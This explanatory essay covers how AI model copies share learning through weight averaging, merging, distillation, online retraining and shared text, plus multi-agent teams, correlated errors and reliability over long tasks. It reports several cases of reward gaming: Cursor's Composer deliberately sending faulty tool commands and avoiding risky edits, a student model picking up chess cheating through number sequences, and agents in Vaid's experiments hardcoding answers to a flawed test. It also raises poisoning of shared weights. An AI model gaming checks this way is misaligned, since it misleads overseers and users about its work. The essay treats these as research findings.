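Copies can also train separately before they combine what they have learned. In federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each phone trains a copy of a small model on its own data, which stay on the phone, and sends the weight changes to a server. The server averages the changes, counting phones with more data more heavily, and sends the new weights back.

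DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapts this method to language models in separate data centres. Several copies, called learners, start with the same weights, and each takes many ordinary training steps on its own data. A program then works out how far they moved on average:

average change = average over the learners of (new weights − starting weights)

The program treats this average as the direction for one large training step and adds some of the direction from earlier rounds. That produces much better models than simply averaging the learners' weights.

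Douillard and colleagues at Google also removed most of the waiting. Their learners never stop for one another, and a central program collects and updates one twenty-fourth of the weights at each step. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight learners. The ordinary model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the eight-learner model averaged 69.8 and 58.8. The eight learners needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. With failures as frequent as in a 1.2-million-chip cluster, the learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, and the model scored about the same.

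So copies don't need to have matching weights at every step to produce a model that is just as good. But the largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and the million-chip clusters were only simulated. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of computation, DiLoCo's results get worse as developers add learners or let them train longer between exchanges.

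One of Google's experiments shows that the method is sensitive to how a program combines the learners. The team mixed faster and slower chips and let the central program use whichever learners were ready, often only one. The average text score was 51.4, compared with 54.4 when the program waited for all eight learners, and the image score was 25.7, compared with 37.6. When the program waited briefly for more learners, the scores rose to 55.3 for text and 37.0 for images.

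### Two lessons in two weights

A model with just two weights can illustrate what can go wrong when copies combine what they have learned. Suppose two offices start with the same model, with both weights at 0. One office trains its copy to use metric units, which raises the first weight to 1. The other trains its copy to put surnames first, which raises the second to 1.

| | First weight (metric units) | Second weight (surname first) |
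|---|---|---|
| First office's copy | 1 | 0 |
| Second office's copy | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original plus both changes | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the changes halves both lessons, while adding them keeps both in full. But if both offices have taught their copies to use metric units, adding makes the first weight 2, twice the correct value, whereas averaging gives 1. In a real model, each lesson is spread over many weights, so it is hard to tell how much two sets of changes have in common.

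Repeated averaging solves the halving problem. If both copies start again from 0.5 and repeat their lessons, the next average is 0.75, and the one after that is 0.875. DiLoCo can do this because its learners combine their changes repeatedly during training, whereas merging two finished models averages them only once.

Opposite lessons are harder to combine. Suppose one office wants dates with the day first, another wants the month first, and a single weight controls the order. One copy moves the weight to 1 and the other moves it to −1. The average and the sum are both 0, so the lessons cancel no matter how many times the copies repeat them. The model needs another weight that responds to which office is asking, but neither copy needed to learn one for its own office.

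### Merging finished models

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without further training. It is very cheap, and anyone can try it, because people have published thousands of fine-tuned versions of the same open models. The simplest method, called task arithmetic, adds up the changes as in the example:

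merged weights = original weights + sum of (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Merging works best when each model has a clearly separate job. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites earlier work, including a report from the AI company Cohere, in which merged models kept much of each specialist's skill but did not surpass it. The study examines what happens when what the models have learned overlaps or conflicts, as it would if many users had each trained a copy for their own purposes.

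Researchers took four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found 12 published fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions, using six different methods, and ran the results through 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the original and all the versions that went into it. The improvement was generally less than 1% on average.

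More elaborate methods are meant to deal with conflicts. TIES-Merging, for example, keeps only the largest changes, takes a vote on whether each weight should go up or down, and discards the changes that disagree with the result. Hitit and colleagues found that its merged models scored about the same as the originals. This is not very surprising, because they had chosen a setting that reduced each surviving change to a tenth of its size and then divided it by the number of models. With 12 models, each change was applied at less than 1% of its original size.

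All these versions came from the same original. Merging is much harder when two networks started from different random weights, because they may use different units for the same job. Averaging them weight by weight would then combine weights that play unrelated roles, so a program first has to work out which units correspond.

### Learning from another model's answers

Models that don't have matching weights can still learn from each other's outputs. In distillation, one model, the student, trains to imitate another, the teacher. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns a picture probabilities of 0.9 for "dog", 0.06 for "wolf", 0.02 for "fox" and 0.0001 for "cat". A student that gets all these probabilities, instead of only the label "dog", also learns that this dog looks much more like a wolf than like a cat.

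The student's loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

loss = −sum over all answers of [teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)]

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. For language models, these are the probabilities of every possible next token, and the loss compares them at each position in the text.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to move knowledge from a large, expensive model to a small one that companies could afford to run. They noted that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different structure could have the same knowledge. If knowledge is instead a mapping from inputs to outputs, many different sets of weights can encode it.

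Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) describes distillation as less effective than sharing weights, though it works quite well. He suggested that different parts of one brain might teach each other through distillation. The human visual system has about 10 trillion synapses, but a child's eyes fixate on only about a billion points in ten years. Learning from neighbouring areas as well as from the eyes could help explain how so few fixations train so many synapses.

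A human teacher can pass on only a small part of what a distillation teacher can. A doctor looking at a scan with a student may say that a shadow is probably a cyst and possibly a tumour, but can't give a probability for everything else it might be.

### Traits that travel in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer an animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy came to prefer the same animal. Cloud and colleagues called this **subliminal learning**.

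The proposed explanation depends on the two models having started with the same weights. A liking for owls is a small change spread over many weights, and that change also slightly alters which numbers the model writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to write those numbers, its weights tend to change in the same direction, so it picks up the liking too. In a different model, learning the same numbers would change the weights differently. The liking did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model in the Qwen family.

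Later experiments found that starting the student and teacher from the same model helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted a student as a success if it gave that animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. In one family of small models, 97% of students succeeded when they came from the same model as their teacher, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% succeeded, and the typical rise was 0.8 percentage points.

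When students instead trained on the teacher's full probabilities, the preference passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. The probabilities contained much more information than the numbers, including small changes in the likelihood the teacher assigned to animal words.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did get the effect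 when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The effect clearly doesn't require LoRA in every model, but it seems easy to disrupt.

Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, such as the number of times "e" occurs in a list of words. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, about half as large a gain as the teacher's, which reached 95.2%. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, passed on only partially, and only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

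Copying the weights would pass on all of a skill, so nobody would choose this method to share one between copies. The method matters more because it can spread bad habits unnoticed. In another of the experiments, Dubiński and colleagues pushed a teacher towards cheating at a computer chess game, then trained a student on the teacher's output, in which a developer would have seen only number sequences. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

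### Do deployed copies pool what they learn?

Developers routinely share learning between copies of a model during training. Hinton's argument would have much larger consequences if deployed copies could do the same, so that what one copy learned in an accounts office on Monday reached all the others by Tuesday.

The closest match in everyday use is Google's Gboard phone keyboard, which has used federated averaging for years to improve its suggestions. Many phones train copies of a model on what their owners type, and a server averages the changes. But a next-word model that Andrew Hard and colleagues described in 2018 had only 1.4 million parameters, about a millionth as many as the largest language models.

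Among larger models, Cursor's have the best-documented record of learning from use. The company retrains its autocomplete model, Tab, and now also its programming agent, Composer, on what users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user doesn't, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. It therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

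In March 2026 Cursor described doing much the same with Composer, which writes and edits whole sections of code. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version to check that it isn't worse, and releases it. In a comparison with real users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

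Those gains are small, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day. Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model sent a faulty command to one of its tools, so it learned to send one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking users questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers changed the rewards to stop both habits.

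Cursor collects its copies' experience in one place, trains one new set of weights and sends it to everyone, whereas the copies in Hinton's description train themselves and then average their weights. The result is similar for users, since what happens in one session can affect every copy a few hours later. But the signal is so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress, and in batches of that size one team's habits have almost no effect on the weights.

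Other companies sell similar retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory lets clients connect an open model to their own software and retrain it on feedback from use, and that the legal AI company Harvey is one of its customers. Such retraining pools experience within one business, where people are more likely to want the same things.

Leading laboratories appear to pool the daily experience of a general-purpose model's copies through weights only by training later models on some users' conversations. Patel wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that combining many separately updated sets of weights might be harder than updating one user's copy, but expected researchers to solve that too.

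Research on the problem is active but mostly small in scale. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues had models write down lessons from two text-based puzzle games and then trained those lessons into the weights by self-distillation. The improved model then played more games and wrote new lessons. Its success rate rose with each round, and by the third round one model's answers were about 30% shorter. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and each round of training took at least 1,280 games.

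*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applied a similar idea to real conversations. If a user replies "shorter, please", the model can produce a better answer to the original request when it has that reply, and training can move its original answer toward the better one. The method improved scores on standard tests without damaging other abilities.

A request for a shorter answer may apply only to that user, or only to that question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that a model has to learn when each change should apply as well as what to change, and that some replies give no reliable reason for a lasting change. The example of the two offices and their dates shows the same problem. Training on pooled sessions could solve it if the sessions record who was asking, which is an advantage over merging finished copies.

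Pooling also gives users some control over a model that other people rely on. Patel asks how a company would stop a user from planting a hidden instruction or a malicious tendency in the shared weights. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that harmful training data can look harmless, which makes such tampering harder to prevent.

A company could avoid both problems by giving each user a separate set of weights, but that would be expensive. Chips run a large model efficiently only when they serve many conversations with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that this takes more than 2,400 conversations for a model like DeepSeek V3, and that a person running their own version alone might use over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work. A large firm could keep its own version busy enough to afford weights that learn from its staff, but most other people would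 have to share weights with other users.

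## What do many copies gain by working together, and what do they lose by being alike?

Copies can also use text to share what they learn, without changing their weights. If one copy writes a note where other models will read it, even a different company's model can use it.

### Messages, files, databases and lessons

The simplest way for agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) to share text is to send each other messages. Messages suit questions and warnings, but agents that start later miss them. Shared files remain available to those agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. Before starting a job, each agent saved a small file named after that job so the others would choose a different one. A database works better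 for large teams because hundreds of agents can write to it at once and each can retrieve only the entries it needs.

Stored lessons can outlast the project that produced them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had models act as customer-service agents for a bank, with about 700 policy documents to search. A model tried each of 97 tasks four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and saved a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

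Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without lessons and 28.9% when it read lessons collected by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. That was higher than Sonnet's own 24.8% without lessons. With its own lessons, Mistral succeeded only 23.7% of the time, even on its fourth attempt at each task.

The lessons came from the same 97 tasks Mistral was tested on, though, and many of them from the correct answers. The simulated customers varied their wording, so the model still had to recognize each situation, but the experiment doesn't show that lessons help with new kinds of request. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

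### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

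Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could see which pieces were ready to prove. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so agents seldom interfered with each other's work.

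The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes a similar correction on the third day, when one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed a limit on the denominators in certain series. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned approach.

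People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote none of the mathematics during the run. The agents did rely on a great deal of earlier human work, since they followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built their proof on Mathlib (the main community library of Lean proofs) and adapted 106 files from two human projects.

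In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The lead agent was instructed to divide the problem among 999 helpers. The agents kept their proofs in a shared repository and used a database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

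The second team wrote about 2 billion tokens, a third as many as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long. That was 2 million tokens per agent, so no agent could have kept even its own work in a single context window, and the team needed the shared record.

The second team had at least ten times as many agents and finished about nine times faster, but its size doesn't account for all of the speedup. It also used a newer model and started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results already proved in the first run. Much of the work of dividing up the problem was therefore done before the 1,000 agents began.

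### Which jobs split well?

Formal proof is close to ideal for a team because, once the statements are fixed, an agent can prove one without knowing how anyone will prove the others, and Lean checks each proof.

Carlini's compiler project ran into trouble when the work was no longer easy to divide among its 16 agents. At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent picked a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which was a single enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by letting an established compiler handle most of the files and giving Claude's compiler a random selection of the rest, so that different agents met different bugs.

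*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, giving both the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the same arrangement lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%. To make a stone wall, an agent must look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall, in that order. In the team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole job in less time than the team took to discuss it.

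Averaged across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents. In a later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a team helped was how well one agent did alone. Extra agents seldom helped once that score was high, and the earlier version put the threshold at about 45%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

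These results don't contradict the Fermat proofs. With a fixed budget, every message uses up computing power that could have gone into the task. A company that pays for 1,000 agents has a far larger budget and mainly wants to finish sooner. But even then, the steps that have to happen in order limit how much time it can save:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that must happen in order and *n* is the number of workers. If *s* is a tenth, 1,000 workers are less than ten times as fast as one. The same limit applies to people and agents.

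Communication also takes more work as a team grows. A team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. That is a poor guide to the best team size, because total token use rose with every agent added and the measure ignores the quality of the work. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Both Fermat teams avoided most one-to-one conversations by communicating through a shared record.

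### How people learn together

People worked out most of these arrangements long before computers. Writing lets someone learn from a stranger who died centuries ago. Teaching is slower, but a teacher can notice what a pupil has misunderstood. Specialisation means that a surgeon doesn't have to know how to make a scalpel. Together, these practices produce what anthropologists call cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one knew, until the group has tools that no member could have invented alone.

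Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in 2016 that innovation comes from a "collective brain" of connected people more than from lone geniuses. They said innovation depends on how many people can learn from one another, how faithfully they copy and how much they differ. In an earlier experiment by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, volunteers learned to reproduce a complicated picture with image-editing software, then passed on advice to the next group. Each person could learn from five predecessors in some chains and from only one in others. After ten rounds, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one.

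Copies of a model are extremely well connected and can pass on text without error. They do worse on the third condition because they all start with the same knowledge and habits.

The fair comparison for a fleet is therefore an organisation, not one mathematician. The November team had a manager, a division of labour, an archive and an independent checker. Even Wiles had help from a reviewer, whose question exposed a serious gap in the first version of the proof, and from a former student, Richard Taylor, who worked with him to repair it.

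The nearest human counterpart is a community project to formalize the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started it in 2024, and people expected it to take years. The agents were much faster, but Anthropic acknowledges that most of the agents' September code isn't in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard still judged the code robust enough to build on.

### Five votes or one?

An organisation can ask several people the same question and go with the majority. Suppose five voters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

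exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.205

exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410

all five right: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

If five members of a group are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the other four votes add nothing, and the group is right 80% of the time.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the average correlation between voters' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, a group of *n* is worth roughly this many independent votes:

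effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company that uses models from several developers to make errors more independent may still find that the models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with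 an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

Groups of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of such questions, about twice as many as the models. The figures for people are probably slightly too high, because the estimate uses ten people instead of nine and treats them as interchangeable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Not all of this agreement is peculiar to machines, since some wrong answers would tempt people too. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily make more independent errors.

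The correlation was higher still in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of three models. At that level, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent votes. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but takes it from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions.

Different models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that the replies formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. It found one dominant metaphor, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of replies, and a long tail of rarer ones, including a pickpocket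 and a glacier. The paper also points out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be, and comparing time to a river is a very old human habit.

### A cheat that spreads

A shared record can spread bad habits as efficiently as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and had access to some of its tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected wrong answer, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

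Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The table shows what happened once agents had seen a cheat.

| Situation | Cheated after exposure | Comparison |
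|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% | No matched group |
| The same agent moved on to a new problem with an empty record | 70% | 32% if its first record had also been empty |
| A fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32%, as above |
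| Networks of 256 agents, each seeing six neighbours' code | 44% with a cheating neighbour | 2% of the rest |

The evidence is strongest where Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, because only the label could have caused the difference. The result for networks is weaker because, on one of the problems, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so some of the gap between 44% and 2% may be due to the problem rather than the agents' neighbours.

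Vaid suggests two explanations for why agents copied cheats, and both are probably right. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. The second would explain why agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was already labeled "accepted".

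People also break rules more readily when they see that others have. In a 2008 field experiment in the Netherlands, Kees Keizer and colleagues hung flyers on parked bicycles. When the nearby wall was clean, 33% of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when it was covered in graffiti. Vaid's experiments didn't include people, so they can't show whether agents are more easily influenced than human programmers.

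The results depend heavily on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a team made entirely of gpt-5.6-luna agents, nearly every member had the same weakness. This ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Can a company restore the variety?

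Copies with identical weights still behave differently if they receive different instructions or information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gave three copies of one model different input and used each to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single copy.

Rewording the instructions is less reliable. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of metaphor variety nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Kohli tried different wordings on the panel of nine models and got the same 2.2 votes each time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that to 1.9, and so did keeping only the best model from each family.

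Giving agents different roles changes what they look for. Carlini had one agent remove duplicated code, another criticize the design and a third make the compiler faster. Checking another agent's work is also a different task from producing it, which may be why copies of one model caught so many false statements in the Fermat project.

Different models can help one another too. Claude Sonnet 5's score on the banking tasks rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read lessons from Mistral, a much weaker model. Some of those lessons contained verified answers, so the gain didn't come purely from a second point of view.

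A check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement can catch errors that all the agents share. If every agent in the Fermat project had believed the same faulty proof, Lean would still have rejected it. Few jobs have a checker as reliable as Lean, and the agents in Vaid's experiments learned to cheat because their checker was faulty.

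## Who performs a skill more steadily over long stretches?

People may do badly at something they know how to do because they are tired, like a guard at the end of a night shift, or out of practice, like a violinist who hasn't played for a year. Even a fresh, well-practised clerk adding up a long column of figures can slip near the top and get every later subtotal wrong. A language model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or rusty, but it does make slips that spoil its later work, and these limit how long a job it can finish.

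### Tired people and rusty skills

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face, one step a second. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half hour, and the volunteer had to press a key each time. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came early. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline.

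People perform even less steadily when they lack sleep. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that people who had been awake for 17 hours did as badly on a hand-eye tracking task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as people at 0.10%. Moderate sleep loss also adds up. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who spent six hours a night in bed for two weeks had about as many lapses of attention by the end as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepy.

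Skills also fade when people stop using them. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 studies of skills that people had learned but not practised since. The loss was close to zero within a day and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap does worse than about 92% of people did just after training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues found the same difference in 2014 among airline pilots, who normally leave much of the flying to the autopilot. In a simulator, the pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display.

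### Why a model doesn't tire

Because its weights don't change, a model with fixed weights has no forgetting curve and keeps skills it doesn't use. It also doesn't tire, because it runs the same calculation for every token no matter how many requests the chips have already handled.

On Mackworth's test, a model that received each step of the pointer as a separate question would be as likely to catch a double step in the second hour as in the first. If it kept the whole session in one context window, its input by the end would include up to 7,200 steps and its own answers. Its accuracy could then change even though its weights stayed the same, because models use long texts less reliably than short ones and this text would also contain any mistakes the model had made. Starting a fresh context window would immediately reverse any decline.

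A product can still get worse suddenly if its makers change it. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, after OpenAI released a new version. In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that run it. One fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour. Customers who need steady results therefore have to watch for changes to the service, even though a version's weights don't wear out.

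### When small errors add up

Suppose a job consists of separate steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole job. The chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of job that succeeds half the time:

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
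|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete a job with about ten times as many steps at the same chance of making no mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a clerk, though it leaves out the important ability of both people and models to notice and fix their mistakes.

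Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

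To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the record was long. As the share of wrong answers in the record rose, the large models got worse too. A language model learns in pretraining to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is quite likely to continue with another wrong sum.

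Reasoning before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. In their written reasoning, they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers. For models that answered at once, deleting the old turns helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

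Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models are from 2025, but newer ones also depend on written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write anything before the answer, and GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes.

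Sinha and colleagues contrast the falling accuracy with human performance, which usually improves with repetition. But they didn't test people, and Mackworth's volunteers got worse at a task much simpler than addition. A person adding numbers for two hours would probably improve at first and then start making more mistakes.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that a small model can complete a very long task if the software around it is strict enough. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and the model, GPT-4.1 mini, made all of them correctly.

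It never saw the whole job. Each request contained the method for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move. Old mistakes therefore could not fill the context window. The software threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more often wrong, and repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the errors are independent, the chance that the winning answer is right is at least

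1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)³)

A model that gets each move right 99.8% of the time would normally have a 50% chance of making about 350 moves without a mistake. With the vote, it would make about eight mistakes per billion moves and have a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without any.

Voting helps much less when the errors are alike, as they often are among copies of one model. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote barely lengthened the sums their models could do, which suggests that much of the success on the puzzle came from splitting it into single moves. Few jobs can be split so neatly. The models working on the puzzle were also given the method, and an ordinary computer program that follows it can solve the puzzle in seconds.

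People use the same remedy when a mistake would be serious. Two nurses may separately check the dose of a high-risk drug, and double-entry bookkeeping records each payment twice so that mismatched totals reveal a mistake. These checks make a hospital or an accounts office steadier than any one person who works there.

### Code that gets worse with every change

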